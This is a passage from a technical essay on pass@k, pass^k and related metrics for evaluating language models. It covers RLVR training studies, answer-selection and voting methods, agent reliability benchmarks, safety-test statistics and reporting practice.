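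With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ordinary GRPO forgot 6.3% of problems and newly solved 5.4%, which Kim and colleagues describe as a net loss. These figures are averages over five benchmarks, three of which are AIME exams with 30 problems each. Converting their results to numbers of problems, out of 630 in total, changes the picture:

| | Forgotten | Newly solved | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 13 | 17 | +4 |
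| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Flat-RLVR | 9 | 17 | +8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Flat-RLVR | 28 | 55 | +27 |

The net loss becomes a small net gain, and on the Llama model the new method does slightly worse than ordinary GRPO. Both ways of averaging are acceptable, so a conclusion that depends on which one is used is weak.

Some of these problems would have switched between solved and unsolved without any training. Kim and colleagues used n = k = 256, and a model with a p = 1/256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt solves it in 63% of such tests. Two tests of the same model would give different results for that problem 46% of the time, so the model would seem to have forgotten how to solve it or newly learned to. To find out how much training changed, an evaluator should test the base model twice and count the problems whose results differ.

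(The scores at the endpoint are multiples of 1/30 here too, but the pass@1 scores aren't, as expected from the unbiased formula.)

The grader may also have failed to recognise some correct answers on MATH500, because many of them are expressions. None of the models got much above 73% on MATH500 at k = 256, although Qwen2.5-7B reached 96% in the tests by Yue and colleagues. The small Qwen model solved more than 95% of AMC23, where answers are whole numbers, even though its pass@1 was lower there than on MATH500.

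The programming results are more convincing. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5B coding model three times with each method and tested it on MBPP:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.3% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| Flat-RLVR | 54.5% | 89.6% |

GRPO's loss of almost 6 points at k = 256 is clear, because the 95% intervals extend at most 1.6 points either way. Programs that have to pass tests are unlikely to succeed by lucky guessing. Flat-RLVR avoided about two-thirds of the loss but gave up 2 points of pass@1.

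### Training directly for pass@k

If rare successes show unused ability, training that gives them more weight should help. Ordinary RLVR maximises the average of p. *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, by Walder and Karkhanis, maximises pass@k instead. Each problem's gradient keeps the same direction but is multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the same factor by which pass@k magnifies errors in the estimated success rate. For k = 8, hard problems therefore get the most weight, and a problem with p = 0.5 gets almost none.

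The true p is unknown during training, so Walder and Karkhanis adjust the rewards of the n sampled answers. Each answer belongs to a share k/n of all groups of k answers, and its new reward is the share of groups that contain both it and at least one correct answer. For a correct answer, this is k/n. For a wrong answer, it is k/n multiplied by the chance that k − 1 of the other answers include a correct one. With n = 16 and k = 8:

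| Correct answers | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 | (none) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Training depends on differences between rewards. A single success among 16 answers has a large effect, but ten successes have none, because every group of eight then includes a correct answer. When all 16 answers are wrong, there is still nothing to learn from.

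In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, Walder and Karkhanis found that models trained for a larger k solved more and harder problems. Starting with a large k and later reducing it to 1 improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Training for pass@k also made progress on a difficult set of tasks where ordinary training stalled. These results are direct evidence that some rare successes can become more frequent without a teacher.

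The benefit isn't always large. Kim and colleagues also tested F-GRPO, which multiplies each problem's weight by 1 minus the model's observed success rate. This is the weighting for pass@2, apart from GRPO's own scaling. Average pass@256 was higher with F-GRPO than with GRPO, at 65.2% versus 64.8% on the Qwen model and 50.3% versus 48.4% on the Llama model, but both differences were within the noise. Pass@1 fell by 0.8 points on one model and rose by 0.4 on the other.

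Methods like these also need some correct samples to learn from. They would have little to reinforce on the logic questions where eight samples from Qwen2.5-7B recovered only about 2% more answers than its most probable answer did.

### How rare is too rare?

GRPO learns from a problem only when the group contains both correct and wrong answers. Cai and colleagues give the probability of this for a group of G independent answers as

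1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

The probability that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is pass@G minus pass^G, where pass^G is the probability that all G attempts succeed. For training with groups of eight, pass@8 is more informative than pass@256 because it gives the share of groups that will contain at least one success.

The long training run by Yue and colleagues used groups of eight and batches of 128 problems. Over 450 steps, it would have visited each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. If p stayed the same throughout, the expected number of useful groups would be:

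| Success rate p | Chance that a group is useful | Useful groups in 29 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 3% | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 16.5 |

In practice p changes, since a model can learn from one problem how to solve another. But the calculation helps explain why so much of the base model's pass@256 never became pass@1. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 67.2% of the training problems at least once in 256 attempts. After 450 steps on those problems, its pass@1 was 42.5%. On the held-back problems, where remembering answers couldn't help, its pass@1 was 28.3%, compared with an initial pass@256 of 69.1%. Longer or better training might have raised pass@1 further, but on the held-back problems it rose by only 1.2 points in the last 150 steps.

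A more direct test is to fine-tune a model on its own correct solutions, which adds no information except which answers were right. Wen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B and found that it began to guess less. When they fine-tuned the same base model on DAPO-Qwen-32B's solutions, its pass@1 nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B's. The base model could learn to solve these problems much more reliably, but one round of training on its own correct solutions was not enough.

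To test whether a model's rare successes show unused ability, an evaluator could select problems that it solves in 1% to 5% of attempts and remove those it solves through unsound reasoning. She would train the model on its own correct solutions to half of the remaining problems, then measure pass@1 on the other half with fresh samples. She should also measure pass@1 on that half for a copy without this training, because a model tends to score somewhat higher the second time on problems chosen for its low scores.

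## Choosing which k to report

The right measure depends on how many attempts the user makes, whether anyone can tell which ones worked, and what a failure costs.

| Situation | Measure |
|---|---|
| The user takes the first answer | pass@1 |
| The user makes up to k attempts and can check them reliably | pass@k |
| The user makes k attempts but has no reliable check | accuracy of the answer finally chosen, with pass@k as its upper limit |
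| All k attempts have to succeed | pass^k |
| One success in k attempts would do harm | pass@k, counting the harmful result as a success |

### Picking one answer from many

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the unit tests. A programmer with a good test suite has something close to that oracle. Someone using code autocomplete has no tests for the next few lines and wants to see one suggestion, so the software has to choose a sample some other way.

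The Codex paper measured how much the method of choosing a sample matters, using Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct stand-alone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log-probability per token was chosen, and 77.5% when the unit tests were used to choose. Choosing by log-probability therefore achieved about a sixth of the gain possible with the tests.

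Newer selection methods recover more of it. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had two Qwen models make 16 attempts at each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. They then compared ways of choosing one patch (a proposed code change) from the 16:

| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
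| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by another model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Another model's rating of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Another model's checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The benchmark's own hidden tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The first row is pass@1 and the last is pass@16. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the code and wrote a checklist of what a good fix should do, and GPT-5 marked each patch against it. The checklist closed 56% of the gap between pass@1 and pass@16 for Qwen3-Coder and 63% for Qwen3-32B. But it requires access to two other models, and a user who has them could also ask one to fix the bug directly.

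The gain was smaller in a test with stronger models. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) took one attempt from each of three models on SWE-bench Verified. The attempts solved 76.1% of the problems on average, the ones their grader chose solved 78.2%, and at least one of the three was correct on 84.4%. The last figure isn't a pass@3 for any one model. It is hard to judge which of several long, plausible attempts is correct. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an ordinary model grader gave two attempts the same score 27% of the time. Kwok and colleagues reduced ties by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigned to each, instead of using only the most likely one. Given one correct and one failed attempt, their best version still preferred the failed one about 22% of the time.

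When answers are short, as in mathematics, the usual way to choose among samples is to take the most common answer. If the model favours a wrong answer, drawing more samples can make the result of this vote worse. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. Its pass@8 on this problem is 94%. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, because the favoured wrong answer is more likely to be the most common in a larger sample.

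Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as samples are added, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. They tested this on MATH-500 with 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small 2024 model. About 27% of single samples were correct. At least one of the 256 was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting gave the correct answer on only 45% and hardly improved after 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting still did much better than a single sample because wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

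Voting works less well when a problem has several correct answers, because they split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested this on 126 problems about cause and effect. It reports that, for two trained versions of a model, voting stopped improving after 16 samples, while a program that checked each answer's validity kept finding more correct answers up to 32 samples.

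Letting a model overrule the majority vote can do more harm than good. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a study of planning tasks, a model acting as checker corrected 90 wrong majority decisions but overturned 175 correct ones. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found a similar problem with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the checker and the vote disagreed and one of them was right, the checker was right at most a third of the time. These checkers were not specifically trained to check answers, and larger or trained ones may do better.

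When users can't reliably check answers, an evaluator should therefore report the accuracy of the answer the system chooses and explain how the system chooses it. The evaluator should also report pass@k, because the difference between the two scores shows how much a better selection method could improve accuracy.

### When every attempt must succeed

A customer service agent that issues the right refund on one attempt in eight is not much use, even though its pass@8 may be high. For such agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For one problem it equals p^k, where p is the success rate on a single attempt, and the benchmark's score is the average over all problems. At p = 0.9, pass@8 is 99.999999% and pass^8 is 43%. A pass^8 of 90% requires p = 0.987.

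The unbiased estimator for one problem is the share of groups of k samples in which every sample is correct:

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With 14 of 16 samples correct, the estimate of pass^8 is 3,003/12,870, or 0.233. Swapping successes and failures turns pass^k into 1 minus pass@k, so the earlier error formulas also work for pass^k if p and 1 − p are swapped. Small samples cause the same problem in the opposite direction. A model that succeeds in all eight attempts gets an estimated pass^8 of 1, but at 95% confidence the true value could be as low as 0.05.

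In τ-bench, the agent looks up and changes records in a shop's or an airline's database while talking to a customer played by another language model. An attempt passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. On the 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 (the same as pass@1) of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the grader misses some errors. For example, an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by returning an item without first asking the customer to confirm.

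Pass^8 describes eight attempts at the same task. If GPT-4o handled eight different requests drawn at random from tasks like these, the chance of getting all eight right would be 0.61^8, or about 2%. Pass^8 is higher, at 25%, because GPT-4o did some tasks reliably, which raises the average of p^8. A company can estimate how often an agent will get through a day of varied requests without an error by raising pass@1 to the power of the number of requests, rather than by using pass^k.

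Newer agents have the same weakness. *E-Bench* (2026) ran 11 models three times on tasks that required exact changes to the data in software products. Kimi K3 had the best average, 73.8%, with a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%. GPT-5.5 was almost 5 points behind it at pass@3 but about 1 point behind at pass^3. On Bank-World, Grok 4.7 was far ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol at pass@8, but at pass^8 Grok 4.7 scored 0% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 20%.

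Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that need to be consistent. It says that the first attempt often matters most for coding, and that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%. The claim about k = 10 is roughly right for a single task with a middling success rate, but not necessarily for a benchmark. Model B, which always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, scores 50% on both measures at every k.

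A metric's name can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues argue that engineers run a coding agent once and need it to work, which is a good reason to report pass@1. But their "reliability@k" is the ordinary pass@k formula applied to full runs. A reliability@5 of 0.988 means that at least one of five runs would probably succeed. A model with a 0.6 chance of success per run on every task would score slightly higher.

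Google DeepMind applied the stricter measure to easy questions in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related questions. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires consistent success across repeated runs and related prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

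Small error rates add up quickly. If each attempt has a 97% chance of success, four independent attempts all succeed only 88.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question for the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. The scores therefore probably understate how reliable these models are on simple questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who works only with text should expect fewer failures.

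### When one success does harm

Safety testers sometimes count a harmful result as a success, such as when a model complies with a request it should refuse. A low pass@1 can then be falsely reassuring. If pass@1 is 0.1% on every prompt, someone who tries one prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the harmful result at least once.

If real requests resemble the test prompts, the expected number of harmful results is pass@1 times the number of requests. With a pass@1 of 0.1%, ten million requests would produce about 10,000 harmful results. Kazdan and colleagues point out that model providers serve hundreds of millions of users a day, so even very rare failures can happen often.

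Testers need pass@k, not pass@1, to find the chance that one determined person succeeds in making a model fail. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 0.1% on 1,000 prompts, counting a model failure as a pass. One model fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, so its pass@1,000 is 63%. The other always fails on a single prompt and never on the rest, so its pass@1,000 is still 0.1%. The second model has one specific fault that its developer could find and fix.

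A small test with no harmful results proves little about large k. After 100 safe attempts at a prompt, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence only rates above 3%, and at 3% a person with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. To show with the same confidence that 1,000 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing the harmful result, the tester would need about 28,400 safe attempts in a row. Forecasting from fewer attempts requires assumptions about how the rates vary between prompts.

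A person who learns from failed attempts may succeed sooner than the formula for independent attempts predicts, so pass@k isn't an upper limit on the risk. But a provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests reduces the number of attempts a person gets. A risk assessment should choose k based on how many attempts someone could realistically make, and explain that choice.

The same applies to tests of whether a model can do dangerous work at all. "The model completed 13 of 20 tasks" could describe one attempt per task or the best of ten. A model with p = 0.1 on every task would complete about two of the 20 with one attempt each and about 13 with ten. A safety report should therefore state the number of attempts at each task, whether one success counted as completing the task, and whether the model received any feedback between attempts. If the model received feedback, the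 result isn't pass@k, though it may be closer to what a real user could achieve.

### Comparing models at equal cost

Eight attempts by a cheap model may cost as much as one attempt by an expensive model, so comparing both at k = 1 can favour the wrong one. When answers can be checked reliably, it is fairer to give both models the same budget and allow each as many attempts as that budget covers.

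Suppose the expensive model solves 80% of problems at $8 per attempt. Two cheaper models cost $1 per attempt, and both have a pass@1 of 30%. The first has p = 0.3 on every problem. The second has p = 0.6 on half of the problems and zero on the rest. If the user stops at the first correct answer, the results are:

| | Problems solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive model, one attempt | 80% | $8.00 |
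| First cheap model, up to eight attempts | 94% | $3.14 |
| Second cheap model, up to eight attempts | 50% | $4.83 |

The two cheap models have the same price per attempt and the same pass@1, but the first is better and cheaper to use than the expensive model, while the second is far worse than the other two. The second also costs more to use than the first because the user uses all eight attempts on every problem it can't solve.

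Without a reliable check, the first cheap model loses its advantage. If a selection method closed half the gap between the model's pass@1 and pass@8, slightly less than the checklist did for the Qwen models, the user would get a correct answer 62% of the time. Selection would also add to the cost. Stroebl's group found that imperfect tests can also stop a weak model from ever matching a strong model's first attempt.

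Selection can be fairly cheap if the system checks only the decisions that need it. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) used a small model to choose between alternative actions at 3.4% of a coding agent's steps. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that MiniMax-M2.7 solved from 75.5% to 77.2% and increased the total cost by 9%. Checking every step cost much more and didn't consistently help.

Instead of sampling many independent attempts, an evaluator can use the budget to have the model revise its answer or make one longer attempt. *Sample More, Reflect Less* compared repeated sampling with two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, and found that sampling did better for the same number of tokens. It tested only small models. On the audit benchmark, one maximum-effort attempt by GPT-6 Astra beat three medium-effort ones at slightly lower cost. An evaluator who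 recommends many short attempts should test whether one longer attempt would do as well.

### What to report

Public evaluators often average several runs of a benchmark to get a more precise pass@1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index uses five runs of 40 science problems, three runs of 66 command-line tasks and one run of 1,000 general questions, all scored as pass@1. The repeats give each of the two smaller sets about 200 attempts, which keeps the sampling standard error below 3.6 points.

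Further attempts at the same problems would soon do little to improve an estimate of how the model performs on other problems. Using Brown's data on two mathematics benchmarks, Bay and Yearick estimate that even 10,000 attempts at each problem give about the same precision as a single attempt at each of roughly twice as many problems.

A report of a pass@k score should include:

- The number of problems, N, and the reason for leaving any out.
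- The number of complete, independent attempts at each problem, n. Attempts that crash or run out of time belong in this number as failures, which is how *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) treats them.
- The number of attempts allowed, k, fixed before anyone sees the results. An evaluator who chose k afterwards could make either Sol or Grok the winner on Bank-World.
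- The estimator. If the score is for one chosen answer, the report should also give the selection method and its cost.
- The temperature, the length limit and any other sampling settings.
- The grader, and what a manual check of its decisions found. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task itself is usually broken.
- A confidence interval, with a statement of whether it covers only these problems or others like them.
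- The number of correct attempts at each problem, from which readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to n.
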